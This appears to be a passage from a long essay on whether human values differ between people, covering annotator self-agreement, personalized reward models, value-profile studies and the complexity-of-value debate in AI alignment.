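If e is 0.2, self-agreement is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%, the rate in the memory study. A second annotator with the same preferences and error rate would also agree with the first 68% of the time, because the calculation doesn't depend on whether both labels come from one person. Self-agreement is therefore the most agreement we can expect between people, and only agreement below that rate is evidence that their preferences differ.

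Without repeated labels, the earlier agreement rates are not evidence that annotators have different values. Two annotators with identical preferences would agree only 72% of the time if each made errors on 17% of pairs. An error rate of about 24% would produce the 63% agreement that Anthropic found.

When there is a shortfall, it understates how much people differ. If two people truly prefer different responses on a fraction d of pairs, then

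agreement between them = self-agreement − d × (2 × self-agreement − 1).

If people agree with themselves 68% of the time and with each other 60% of the time, two people have different preferences on 0.08/0.36, or 22%, of pairs. In the kidney experiments by Boerstler and colleagues, people matched their own answers on the controversial pairs about 80% of the time and other people's 50% to 60% of the time. By the same formula, two participants had different preferences on roughly a third to a half of those pairs. Lasting moral disagreement is therefore easy to detect if people are asked the same questions more than once.

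The ceiling applies only when both kinds of agreement are measured on the same pairs, since people are less consistent on hard pairs. Each participant in the memory study judged answers to their own questions, so the study has no rate of agreement between participants to compare with the 68%. Comparing across studies gives a nonsensical result, because annotators in the earlier projects agreed with each other more often than these ten people agreed with themselves.

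Errors must also be independent. Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, had two annotators rerate 250 texts after four months, mostly ones on which their original ratings had clashed. The new ratings correlated at 0.58 and 0.42 with the same annotator's old ones, but at 0.68 with each other. One annotator suspected that reading many subjective texts in a row had made later ones seem more objective. If two people's ratings shift in the same way on one occasion, they can agree with each other more than with their own earlier ratings. Conversely, someone who remembers an earlier answer and repeats it will look more consistent than they are.

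A shortfall below the ceiling may also have causes other than values. Saravanan and colleagues point out that lasting disagreement can come from different understandings of the task. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, they will disagree consistently even if both value information and comfort equally. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) found stable differences between annotators even in judgments of whether one sentence follows from another, where values should hardly matter.

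### Labels with no preference behind them

The calculation so far gives every annotator a preference on every pair. But self-agreement would also be 68% if people had firm preferences on 36% of pairs and picked at random on the rest. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI developers should take this possibility seriously and check whether labels express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of response:

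- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to complete the task.
- A *constructed preference* is a judgment that the annotator puts together on the spot, as in Slovic's account of choices, and that may come out differently next time.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from a fault in the process, such as a confusing question or a careless reading.
- A *genuine preference* reflects what the annotator values or likes, though it may not be fully settled.

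They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, improve the questions that lead to constructed preferences and artifacts, and apply methods for representing diverse values only to genuine preferences.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets of 100-point ratings for pairs of very similar items rated by the same annotator. They called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, where people rated chatbot answers, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent.

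The PluriHarms figure overstates error, because more than half of those ratings concerned requests that differed in meaning, so a gap of 15 points could be correct. The requests that meant the same thing are better evidence, and 17% of their paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request worded differently.

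In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent cases involved exactly the same request and response. The researchers classified 25 of them (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, 4 (9%) as artifacts and one (2%) as a genuine preference. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The 44 cases include only ratings that had already changed by at least 15 points, so the 2% figure doesn't apply to labels in general. The classification also depends partly on content. The researchers count widely varying ratings of a greeting as non-attitudes because a greeting gives people little to have an opinion about.

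Inconsistency can change what a group appears to believe. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of requests. If the inconsistent annotators had no real opinions, the original majority verdict misrepresented the group's values in nearly a fifth of cases.

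Another explanation is that filtering by consistency may remove people with more permissive views rather than people with no views. Someone who rates almost every dangerous request at 100 has little room to be inconsistent, while someone with moderate views uses the middle of the scale, where ratings can move in both directions. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering leads to better reward models.

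### Noise or real differences

Many researchers reject the old assumption that disagreement is noise. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends treating it as a signal and using it to find groups with different preferences. If that is right, averaging erases minority preferences, and developers should model individuals, as the next section describes. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) takes a middle position. It classes disagreement as noise if it comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, and as signal if annotators have to draw on personal beliefs. It advises researchers to work out where their own task falls between the two.

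That advice is sensible, but the nature of the task doesn't settle the matter by itself. A question about a contested moral issue invites people to use their own values, but many people have no settled view on it. The caution from Ghafouri and colleagues is therefore justified wherever nobody has repeated the questions, including in the datasets that Zhang and colleagues analysed. That doesn't mean the disagreement is mostly noise. The kidney experiments found large and lasting differences between people. The repeated labels from AI research come from three studies, with ten, 25 and two people, on tasks that mostly don't concern values.

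So far, reward-model data give little evidence about whether people's values differ greatly or hardly at all. Having people repeat a modest number of comparisons would change this. To reliably detect a shortfall of eight points below a ceiling of 68%, a study would need about 560 repeated comparisons by the same people and as many comparisons between people, if all were independent. That is over seven times as many repeats as in the memory study, but only a small addition to a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four labels each. Some developers already include repeats. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a test of how well robots adapt to individual preferences, has participants answer 20 of its 1,800 scenarios twice and gives more weight to participants whose answers are stable.

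## Models fitted to individual people

Some AI researchers fit a separate model to each person who gives feedback, instead of fitting one reward model to everyone's pooled labels. These models come closest to measuring directly the individual remainder, the part of a person's values that general human preferences don't predict. A researcher can predict someone's next choice from what people in general prefer, then predict it again with information about that person. The improvement shows how much that information helps. Random slips in the person's answers don't add to the improvement, because they don't help predict later answers.

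### A few base rewards and a short list of weights

Most people give far too few labels to train a reward model of their own. Low-rank reward models get around this by assuming that everyone's preferences are mixtures of the same few ingredients. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, describe a model of this kind, which works in four steps:

1. A pretrained reward model turns each request and response into an *embedding*, a list of 4,096 numbers that records features of the text. This part of the system stays fixed.
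2. Training finds a few *base rewards*. Each one scores a response by multiplying its 4,096 numbers by a set of coefficients and adding up the results.
3. Each person has one weight for each base reward, and the person's score for a response is the weighted sum of its base rewards.
4. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that the person picks one response over the other.

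The number of base rewards is the model's *rank*. Training adjusts the base rewards and everyone's weights together. For a new person, the base rewards stay fixed and the model estimates only that person's weights.

Suppose there are two base rewards, one for detail and one for warmth. Response A scores 3 for detail and 1 for warmth, while response B scores 1 and 2. Ann's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so her scores are 2.6 for A and 1.2 for B, and the model predicts that she will pick A 80% of the time. Ben's weights are 0.2 and 0.8, so his scores are 1.4 and 1.8, and the model predicts that he will pick A 40% of the time. In practice the base rewards have no names, because training finds whatever combinations of features best predict people's choices.

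As in the worked count, a large part is shared and each person has a few weights. With eight base rewards, the shared table of coefficients has 32,768 numbers, and each person adds only eight.

Bose and colleagues chose the rank by testing values from 2 to 50 on labels they had set aside. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method, which gained little from more than six base rewards. At four bits per weight, six weights take 24 bits. But the test allowed only 40 answers per person, and extra weights are hard to estimate from so little data, which may partly explain why more base rewards helped so little.

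The people in that test were also partly simulated. The test used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated their answers. Participants held separate conversations, so hardly any two judged the same responses. Shenfeld and colleagues needed several people's labels on each pair of responses, so they had language models play the participants and supply the missing labels, and simulated people may well be simpler than real ones.

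A new person needs to give few labels. LoRe used about four per person on PRISM, nine for simulated users in another dataset, and 50 for people comparing summaries of Reddit posts. Shenfeld and colleagues used 10 to 20, choosing the questions whose answers would reveal most about the person's weights. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. A separate model for each person, with no shared base rewards, needed about 25 times as much data to do equally well.

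Each label is a choice between two responses, so it contains at most one bit. If a person's weights come from four labels on fixed questions, the model can distinguish at most 16 kinds of people. (In PRISM, people wrote their own requests, which may reveal a little more.) If such a model predicts individuals much better than a shared one, the differences between people that matter for those choices must be very short to describe.

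Shenfeld and colleagues also tried their method on 28 volunteers. The model estimated each volunteer's weights from 15 choices. Each volunteer then made 15 more choices between an ordinary answer from the language model GPT-4o and a version adapted to those weights. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. The method improved the answers, but the improvement may not have come from tailoring them to each person. If nearly all the volunteers disliked the same thing about GPT-4o's usual style, the same adaptation would have pleased nearly all of them. A stricter test would also have shown each volunteer an answer adapted to somebody else.

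### How much past ratings reveal

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured information about individuals in a way that converts directly into bits. A language model predicts a person's rating by giving a probability to each possible answer, and its loss is

loss in bits = −log₂(probability given to the actual answer).

If the model gives the actual answer a probability of 1/4, the loss is 2 bits. If information about the person raises that probability to 1/2, the loss falls to 1 bit, so the information was worth 1 bit for that rating. Sorensen and colleagues averaged this reduction in loss over many ratings by people who had played no part in training the model.

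They compared several kinds of information. The most complete was a sample of the person's past ratings. They also had a second language model turn those ratings into a value profile, a bulleted list of values and beliefs the person might hold, and tested whether the profile alone was enough. To look for common types of people, they sorted participants into two, four or eight clusters and gave everyone in a cluster the same profile.

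The four largest datasets were OpinionQA, which contains Americans' answers to political and social questions; DICES, in which 160 people judged whether chatbot conversations were toxic; a collection of hate-speech ratings from 864 people; and ValuePrism, which contains moral judgements about a wide range of actions. The figures below are their results converted into bits per rating.

| Dataset | Loss without information about the person | Saved by past ratings | Saved by written profile | Saved by two clusters | Saved by eight clusters |
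|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 1.42 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| DICES | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Hate speech | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| ValuePrism | 1.23 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Written profiles kept between 71% and 94% of the information in past ratings, so a short text can hold most of what a language model can learn about somebody from up to 32 earlier answers. But in the three datasets with human raters, past ratings reduced the loss by only about 14% to 16%. The remaining loss comes partly from careless answers and changes of mind, and partly from stable opinions that the model couldn't infer from the person's other answers.

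Two clusters kept 60% of the information on DICES and just over half on OpinionQA (51% in the article's text, 56% in its detailed results). On OpinionQA, one cluster was mostly liberal and the other almost entirely conservative. On DICES, the clusters mainly separated people who tolerate offensive language from people who react strongly to it, and didn't follow age, sex, race or country. Part of that division may come from how readily people use the word "toxic" rather than from what they care about.

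The clusters worked much less well elsewhere. On hate speech, two clusters gave no improvement and eight kept 46% of the information. The profiles there mention many separate sensitivities, such as to profanity or to stereotyping, which may not occur together. Sorensen and colleagues caution that their procedure, which picked clusters from 100 candidate profiles, may have missed better groupings.

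The ValuePrism analysis treated each of about 4,500 named values, rights and duties, rather than each person, as a separate rater. For example, "individual liberty" might be recorded as approving of refusing a vaccine and "the collective good" as condemning it. Eight clusters kept only 23% of the information, which shows that thousands of different considerations don't fit into eight groups. It doesn't show that individual differences are complex, because a single person may recognise most of these considerations, and people may still differ from each other in only a few ways.

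The savings also determine when a longer description of a person is worth having. On OpinionQA, naming one of two clusters takes one bit and saves 0.13 bits per rating, so the label makes up for its length after about eight ratings. Naming one of eight takes three bits and makes up for its length after about 18. If a written profile takes 300 bits after good compression, it would need roughly 1,800 ratings to do the same. The dataset has only 77 questions, so the short label is a much more efficient description of these particular answers.

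In the survey by Lauderdale and colleagues, a left-right score captured only about a quarter of the stable differences in Americans' policy views. That seems to conflict with Sorensen and colleagues' result because the two percentages have different denominators. Lauderdale and colleagues asked people the same questions twice, so they could detect a lasting opinion on gun control even if it was unrelated to the person's other opinions. Sorensen and colleagues measured only how well some answers predict other answers. Their method can't detect an opinion that predicts nothing else, or an attachment to a particular oak, so their figures are a lower limit on how much people differ.

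### Separating shared preferences from personal ones

LoRe gives each person a single set of weights, which mixes what the person shares with everyone and what is peculiar to them. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split the weights in two:

person's weights = population's weights + person's deviation.

Their method also allows negative weights, so one person can dislike what another likes. LoRe's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. After training, the researchers can measure how much the personal part contributed by setting every deviation to zero and seeing how much less accurate the predictions become.

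They applied this to PRISM, which has only about 15 test comparisons for a typical person, and to Community Alignment, a dataset in which about 15,000 people in five countries chose between chatbot responses. From Community Alignment they took 200 people who had judged responses in English and had made a median of 225 comparisons.

On Community Alignment, the full model predicted about 67% of new choices, three percentage points more than the pretrained reward model it started from. All of that gain came from the shared weights, since removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points. On PRISM, a model fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than a model fitted to someone else.

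One possible explanation is that training held the personal deviations too close to zero, since the method penalises large ones. Eldagla and colleagues tried nine strengths of this penalty, including none at all, and the deviations never helped. Nor did they help for the 37 people who had each made at least 250 comparisons. Learning the weights of 60 new people made predictions slightly worse on average than treating them all as typical:

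| Labels from each new person | Accuracy with shared weights only | Accuracy with personal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The shared preferences, by contrast, carried over from one group to another. When the researchers split 941 people in half and fitted each half separately, the weights from one half predicted 67.0% of the other half's choices, compared with 67.2% for the other half's own weights.

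A method might find no personal differences because it is bad at detecting them, so Eldagla and colleagues first tested theirs on 60 simulated people with known likes and dislikes, who all judged the same set of responses. On 37% of the distinct pairs, at least two of these people disagreed about which response they preferred. One shared direction predicted 52% of choices, hardly better than chance, while each person's own direction predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, a person's own direction predicted their choices 40 percentage points more accurately than another person's direction did.

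The second test used real responses from PRISM. The researchers divided the participants into two groups, gave the groups opposite preferences, and altered the embeddings to match. With 15 comparisons per person, accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%, and the method put 99% of people in the correct group. So even PRISM has enough data per person to reveal a strong preference of this kind. The method was worse at telling many individuals apart. In the simulated population, it matched only about half of the people to their own planted preferences.

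These results contradict those of Bose and colleagues, who reported that LoRe reached 71.0% accuracy on PRISM, compared with 62.5% for a single reward model. Its accuracy was just as high for new people with only four labels each. But Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's released code stored the chosen response as ordinary text and the rejected one as a list, which added brackets and quotation marks to it. A model could therefore identify the "preferred" response from punctuation alone. In their rerun, fixing this lowered accuracy from about 98% to 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model.

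Eldagla and colleagues add that the LoRe team, in private correspondence, attributed the higher published figures to this preprocessing fault. The published PRISM result is therefore not good evidence that four labels are enough to learn much about a person. The fault doesn't undermine the idea of low-rank models, which still work on data with planted differences.

### Why the results depend on the task

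The findings on value profiles and on Reward Basis Decomposition agree on PRISM, the only dataset both studies used. Sorensen and colleagues found that on PRISM, past ratings reduced uncertainty about a person's new ratings by only about 0.01 bits out of 0.99, and written profiles by about 0.03. With just 8,000 ratings, reductions this small could easily be due to chance. Information about the person helped mainly in predicting answers to political questions and judgments of offensive language.

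Some of the tasks measure values more directly than others. People who answer a question about immigration give their opinion on one contested issue. But two chatbot answers differ in length, tone, layout and accuracy all at once, and a person's political or moral views may not affect which one they choose. Zhang and colleagues found that unclear requests and matters of style cause most disagreement between annotators. A profile can therefore describe a person's values well without helping to predict which reply they will prefer when the question has little to do with those values, such as one about necklaces.

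The models also differ in what they can represent. Sorensen and colleagues trained a language model to interpret a profile in light of each question. Reward Basis Decomposition can fit only one fixed direction per person in an embedding. Someone may like long answers about history but short ones about software, and no set of weights will capture that unless the embedding already records the combination. The embedding also comes from a reward model trained to give one score for everybody, and that training may have discarded features that people disagree about.

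The planted preferences don't settle this, because the researchers built them as directions in the same embedding, which is the kind of preference the method can find. Eldagla and colleagues accept that real people's preferences may be weaker, or that the embedding may record them differently.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, make small adjustments to the network itself for each person instead of relying on a fixed embedding. Their model correctly predicted 74.65% of choices between summaries, compared with 73.25% for the best rival using the same underlying network. Some of this modest gain may come from better training rather than from capturing more about each person.

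A shortage of labels probably explains some of the null result, but not all of it. If lasting differences between people had a hundredth of the variance of the noise in one label, the formula for hierarchical models given earlier would move an estimate only 13% of the way from the group's average to the person's own after 15 labels. After 135 labels, about as many as a typical person in Community Alignment supplied for training, it would move the estimate 57% of the way. Differences large enough to matter much should therefore have begun to show in that dataset, at least if they lay along a few directions in the embedding.

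Nobody knows how much better the predictions could have been. If people agreed with themselves only 68% of the time, as in the small memory study, even a perfect model of each person would predict just 80% of their choices. The shared weights predicted about 67%. The 13-point gap could come from personal preferences, or from shared preferences that the embedding fails to capture.

### Giving a model someone's Schwartz profile

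A model can also get a person's values from a questionnaire instead of inferring them from choices. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) used the 19 values from Schwartz's theory, as the worked count did. They surveyed 959 people in the United States with the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire and selected 152 profiles that differed from each other as much as possible. They then had language models give advice on invented dilemmas in which at least two values conflicted.

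Few dilemmas involve all 19 values, so one version of the method picks out the values that matter most in each case. For every value it calculates

priority = person's centred score × relevance to the dilemma,

where relevance is 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose Ann scores 1.2 on security, 0.5 on independence of action and −0.8 on achievement. A dilemma about a job offer has a relevance of 0.5 for security and 1 for the other two. The priorities are then 0.6, 0.5 and −0.8, so the model should stress security and independence. It also receives an instruction to give less weight to achievement, which is relevant but unimportant to Ann.

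Another language model rated how strongly each piece of advice expressed each value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh correlated the order of these ratings with the order in the person's profile. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Information or training | Correlation with the person's ranking |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 |
| All 19 values | 0.29 |
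| The most relevant values | 0.37 |
| The most relevant values, plus extra training on each value | 0.52 |

A person's 19 value weights made a clear difference, while their demographic group added nothing. Selecting the relevant values worked better than supplying all of them, including with a larger commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.35 compared with 0.21). This doesn't mean that two values describe a person, because the selection starts from all 19 weights and different values are relevant to different dilemmas.

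The effect was smaller when humans judged the advice. On a scale from 1 to 6, people rated the selected values at an average of 4.62, versus 4.44 in ordinary advice. Their ratings correlated at 0.48 with the language model's. The study didn't aim to predict what people with these profiles would choose, or whether they would like the advice, so it can't show that 19 weights are enough to describe what somebody cares about.

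The calculation of priorities is almost the same as in the earlier model with fixed weights. Everyone has the same relevance scores, and only the weights differ. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that one dilemma may raise different values for different people. They assume fixed weights and don't test whether fixed weights are enough.

### What the pretrained model already supplies

All of these methods start with a model that has already learned a great deal about people. For example, a low-rank reward model can describe a new person's preferences with a few weights because a network with eight billion parameters has turned the responses into useful features.

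In terms of description length, these studies estimate something like K(person given the pretrained model), but only to the accuracy needed to predict certain answers. They don't measure the size of the shared part.

The prediction losses show how much the shared information improves prediction, but not how long that information is, so they don't measure the shared part either. On OpinionQA, a model that knew only how common each answer was overall would have a loss of 1.86 bits. Knowing the question lowers the loss to 1.42 bits, and knowing the person's past answers lowers it by another 0.23. The question therefore lowers the loss about twice as much as the past answers do.

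The pretrained model is also closer to some people's values than to others'. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that advice was hardest to adapt for people who put power, status or achievement first, and they suspect this is because the models already lean towards caution and concern for others. The length of a person's remainder therefore depends partly on which model it starts from. The model needs more correction for someone with unusual priorities than for someone whose values are equally simple but close to its defaults.

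## What the evidence implies for the complexity of value

The studies described so far suggest an argument about where the complexity of value comes from:

1. Most of the description of any one person's values also describes nearly everyone else's.
2. The individual remainder is short.
3. One person's values are therefore nearly as complex as the average or the distribution of humanity's values, and the complexity-of-value thesis doesn't depend on disagreement between people.

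The claim about disagreement also depends on the shared part being large in absolute terms. In the worked count with a shared part of 1,000 bits, one person's values took only 1,076 bits, which would fit in a text message. If people's values were that simple, the complexity of value thesis would be false for each person.

A long individual remainder wouldn't make the thesis depend on disagreement either, because each person's values would then be complex on their own. Complexity would come mainly from combining people only if each person's values were simple and the differences between people followed no common pattern. The earlier example of an average that has to include everyone's own oak or family song would be such a case if the shared part were small. The most important question is therefore whether one person's values are simple.

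Studies of how people differ can't show how complex the shared part of their values is. Suppose a factory makes a million thermostats that differ only in their target temperature, and a company sells a million copies of a chess program that differ only in how many points they assign to a bishop. In both cases, one number describes how each copy differs from the others, but the chess program is vastly longer than the thermostat's. Similarly, the finding that a few numbers capture much of how people's answers differ is evidence that the unshared part of a person's values has a short description, but it is compatible with a shared part of any size.

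### Why evolution would produce many separate values

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky gives an evolutionary explanation of why human values don't follow from one rule. Natural selection favours genes that leave many copies of themselves, and biologists call this kind of success *inclusive genetic fitness*. An animal that wanted only fitness would have to know what promotes it, and for most of evolutionary history no brain could work that out. Even humans have understood natural selection for less than two centuries.

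Evolution produced brains that found particular things rewarding, such as fatty food, sex, strong alliances and helping siblings, because these tended to lead to reproduction. When humans became able to plan far ahead, they planned how to get the things they already wanted.

If that is right, fitness explains where human drives came from but doesn't provide a short description of them. A program that derived people's values from the rule "leave as many copies of your genes as possible" would wrongly predict that they reject contraception and stop liking sweets that harm their health. An accurate program would have to list the drives separately. Nobody has counted the drives or measured how long a description each one needs. Yudkowsky's phrase "a thousand shards of desire" is a figure of speech, though a thousand drives at 1,000 bits each would come to the million bits assumed in the worked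 count.

A thought experiment in Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) supports the same conclusion. Someone in a wheelchair, whose mother is trapped in a burning building, has a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. The user asks it to move her as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. The user wants her alive, unhurt and not traumatised, and might accept the death of the family dog to save her, but not the death of another person.

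These judgments all come from one person, and hardly anyone would dispute most of them, so the example suggests that even the values people share need a long description. But counting the exceptions overstates that length. An explosion is bad here because it kills the mother, and a device that valued her life and could predict explosions wouldn't need a separate rule against them. Only judgments that don't follow from other values and facts lengthen the description.

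### Why people would share these drives

Yudkowsky argues in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) that everyone must have nearly the same complex mental machinery. If a mechanism in the brain needs six genes working together, and a tenth of the population carries each gene, only one person in a million would have all six, and sexual reproduction would break up the combination in that person's children. Natural selection can therefore build the mechanism only step by step, and each gene must become nearly universal before another that depends on it can offer much advantage.

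Tooby and Cosmides (1990) had developed this argument for personality psychology in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*. They concluded that genetic differences between people mostly produce variations of degree in mechanisms that everybody has. The worked count describes people in much the same way, with one list of values for everyone and different weights for each person.

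A large difference between individuals can take very few bits to describe. Tooby and Cosmides mention that diet determines whether a female ant becomes a worker or a queen, though no diet will turn her into a dog. The shared design includes instructions for both kinds of ant, so one bit specifies which kind a particular ant is. If a harsh or gentle childhood acts on people in a similar way, two people could have very different priorities even though little is needed to describe each of them beyond the shared design.

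Readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that natural selection can preserve several types of individual when each does best while rare. One added that a gene can spread even if only a fifth of the population carries the gene it depends on, provided it does no harm without that gene. These objections count more against the claim that complex adaptations must be universal than against the claim that remainders are short. Yudkowsky already allows for differences between the sexes, where a genetic switch selects between designs that the whole species carries, and a few more switches of that kind would add only a few bits per person.

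Culture is a bigger problem for the evolutionary argument. When a reader asked whether the argument also applied to ideas, Yudkowsky replied that it didn't, because people can change many parts of an idea at once. A moral code can therefore be complicated and confined to one community. The argument gives good reason to expect shared drives, but it doesn't show that people share most of what they learn to value.

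### Limits from the genome

The size of the human genome limits how complex the innate part of anyone's values can be. A program that contained the genome and could simulate how a person develops from it would also contain that person's innate drives, so

K(innate part) ≤ K(genome) + K(the process that turns a genome into a person),

apart from the few bits needed to pick out the drives. A commenter on *What's wrong with simplicity of value*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, took 70 megabytes, as the size of a compressed genome, for a first estimate of the complexity of human values. That figure looks too low for a whole genome. Three billion letters at two bits each take about 750 megabytes, and ordinary compression doesn't shorten DNA very much.

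The 750-megabyte limit is loose. It equals six billion bits, 6,000 times the shared part assumed in the worked count, and much of the genome has nothing to do with values. The second term also matters, because a genome does nothing without a cell to read it. Tooby and Cosmides point out that evolution relies on stable features of the environment as well as genes to supply the information that development needs.

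The genome limit doesn't apply to what people learn, and learned values count too. If someone picked up one bit about what matters in each waking minute, they would have about seven million bits by the age of 20. Values that children everywhere learn are shared, but local teachings, like the Brahmin rules about mourning, add more to the description of humanity's combined values than to the description of any one person's. The genome limit therefore can't show that a person's whole value system has a short description, or that most of it is common to everyone.

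### Values that survive reflection

The most serious objection to the argument is that people may not endorse all the drives that evolution gave them. *What's wrong with simplicity of value* defines a person's actual values as the ones they would hold in *reflective equilibrium*, the point at which further thought would no longer change how they balance their principles and their judgments about particular cases. Much of what people now seem to value might be mere behaviour, which they would discard after enough thought. Its author gets bored, for example, but sees no clear reason to turn that feeling into a preference about the future. Someone with a strong intuition that morality is simple might end up as a utilitarian who cares only about the amount of happiness.

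People also start with different moral intuitions, and the author thinks that reflection drives them apart more than it brings them together. If so, people with the same drives would still end up with different values, and one person's values could be far simpler than humanity's. Suppose that, after reflection, a convinced hedonist's values can be described by an account of pleasure that takes 10,000 bits, while most other people's values take a million. A description of the whole population's values has to cover what the others care about, so it would be about 100 times as long as the hedonist's.

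Arbital's article on the complexity of value concedes that nobody can establish the thesis definitively without first settling what "value" means, for example by defining it in terms of reflective equilibrium. So defenders of the thesis can't dismiss the objection as irrelevant.

A commenter on the LessWrong post replied that very few possible value systems are simple. Brains contain a lot of accidental detail, so expecting it all to reduce to a simple summary is like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner. The author answered that some of this detail, such as the involuntary swearing of some people with Tourette syndrome, clearly isn't part of anyone's values. That seems right. People don't pick values at random when they reflect, and those who prize simplicity may deliberately discard whatever doesn't fit a simple theory.

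A better reply is that utilitarianism only sounds simple. A utilitarian has to decide whether two identical happy minds count twice, how to compare infinite worlds, and whether to maximise total or average happiness. They also have to define pleasure, which includes deciding whether a program that stores its pleasure as a number has an experience ten times more valuable when that number is ten times larger. The author accepted that these problems might defeat an attempt to write the goal directly into an AI, but pointed out that they don't prove human values are much more complex than a pleasure maximiser's. Even a hedonist's goal may be too long to write down, but that doesn't tell us how its length compares with that of most people's values.

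Other commenters argued that some values are hard to discard, since people who love their children don't want to reason themselves out of that love. But false beliefs can also be hard to give up, and that is no reason to keep them. Another suggested that reflection may simplify what people approve of but not what they like, and that a good life needs both. Someone who expects to find a simple answer but hasn't found it yet would have to give an AI their uncertainty in the meantime, and that uncertainty isn't simple.

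The objection succeeds against the evolutionary argument, which explains the drives people have but not which ones they would keep. The objection doesn't show that any actual person's considered values can be described briefly, because nobody has written out such values completely. So the argument from shared drives is stronger for the values people hold now than for those they would hold after long reflection.

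We also don't know whether people's values would converge. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls robust convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Yudkowsky thinks the future would lose all its value if people never got bored with repeating one perfect experience, or if they lived in simulations without contact with reality. Carlsmith has friends who would accept such futures, and it's unclear whether more thought would change their minds.

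### Small differences with large consequences

If people do end up with different values, the number of bits that separates them is a poor guide to how much the difference matters. Carlsmith compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering. The two groups think in similar ways and even read the same blogs. One bit can record the difference between their goals, namely whether pleasure counts. The figures below are invented:

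| Outcome | Pleasure | Suffering | Classical score (pleasure − suffering) | Negative score (−suffering) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world as it is | 50 | 20 | 30 | −20 |
| The same world with a disease cured | 55 | 10 | 45 | −10 |
| A galaxy full of mostly happy people | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 | −1,000 |
| Nobody exists | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A weak AI that could bring about only the first two outcomes would cure the disease under either goal. A powerful AI that could bring about all four would fill the galaxy with people under the classical goal and leave it empty under the negative one. Each side would consider the other's choice worse than the current world.

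AI researchers call this problem *extremal Goodhart*. Two goals may rank familiar options in nearly the same way, but a powerful optimiser searches a much larger range of options, where that agreement can break down. The same reasoning underlies Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. Carlsmith doesn't think this reasoning proves that every small error is disastrous. He cites Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples involve rather specific kinds of small difference. They remove something important entirely, such as consciousness or boredom, instead of slightly changing its weight.

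A change in weights can be much less harmful. Suppose Ann gives freedom a weight of 0.6 and security 0.4, and Ben does the reverse. An AI divides a fixed budget between the two using Ben's weights. If each value has diminishing returns, with its benefit growing with the logarithm of the money spent, the AI spends 60% on security and 40% on freedom. Ann loses about as much as if the AI had used her weights with 8% less money. If the benefits instead grow in proportion to spending, the AI spends everything on security, and Ann gets a third less value than if it had used her weights.

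A remainder of 76 bits might therefore have modest effects if those bits adjust the balance between goods with diminishing returns, or determine almost everything about the future if they specify whether something counts at all. Carlsmith adds that if diminishing returns make people's differences tolerable, developers might be able to give an AI values with diminishing returns too, which would make its errors less dangerous. He also thinks that many humans would do far better with the future than an AI that wanted only paperclips.

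### What language models show about human values

Large language models seem to have learned much of the shared part, which raises the question of whether human values were ever as hard to specify as the thesis suggests. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, should revise their views. They had treated *value identification*, specifying a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones, as a major difficulty. GPT-4, then a recent OpenAI model, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was good and use its answer as an adequate value function.

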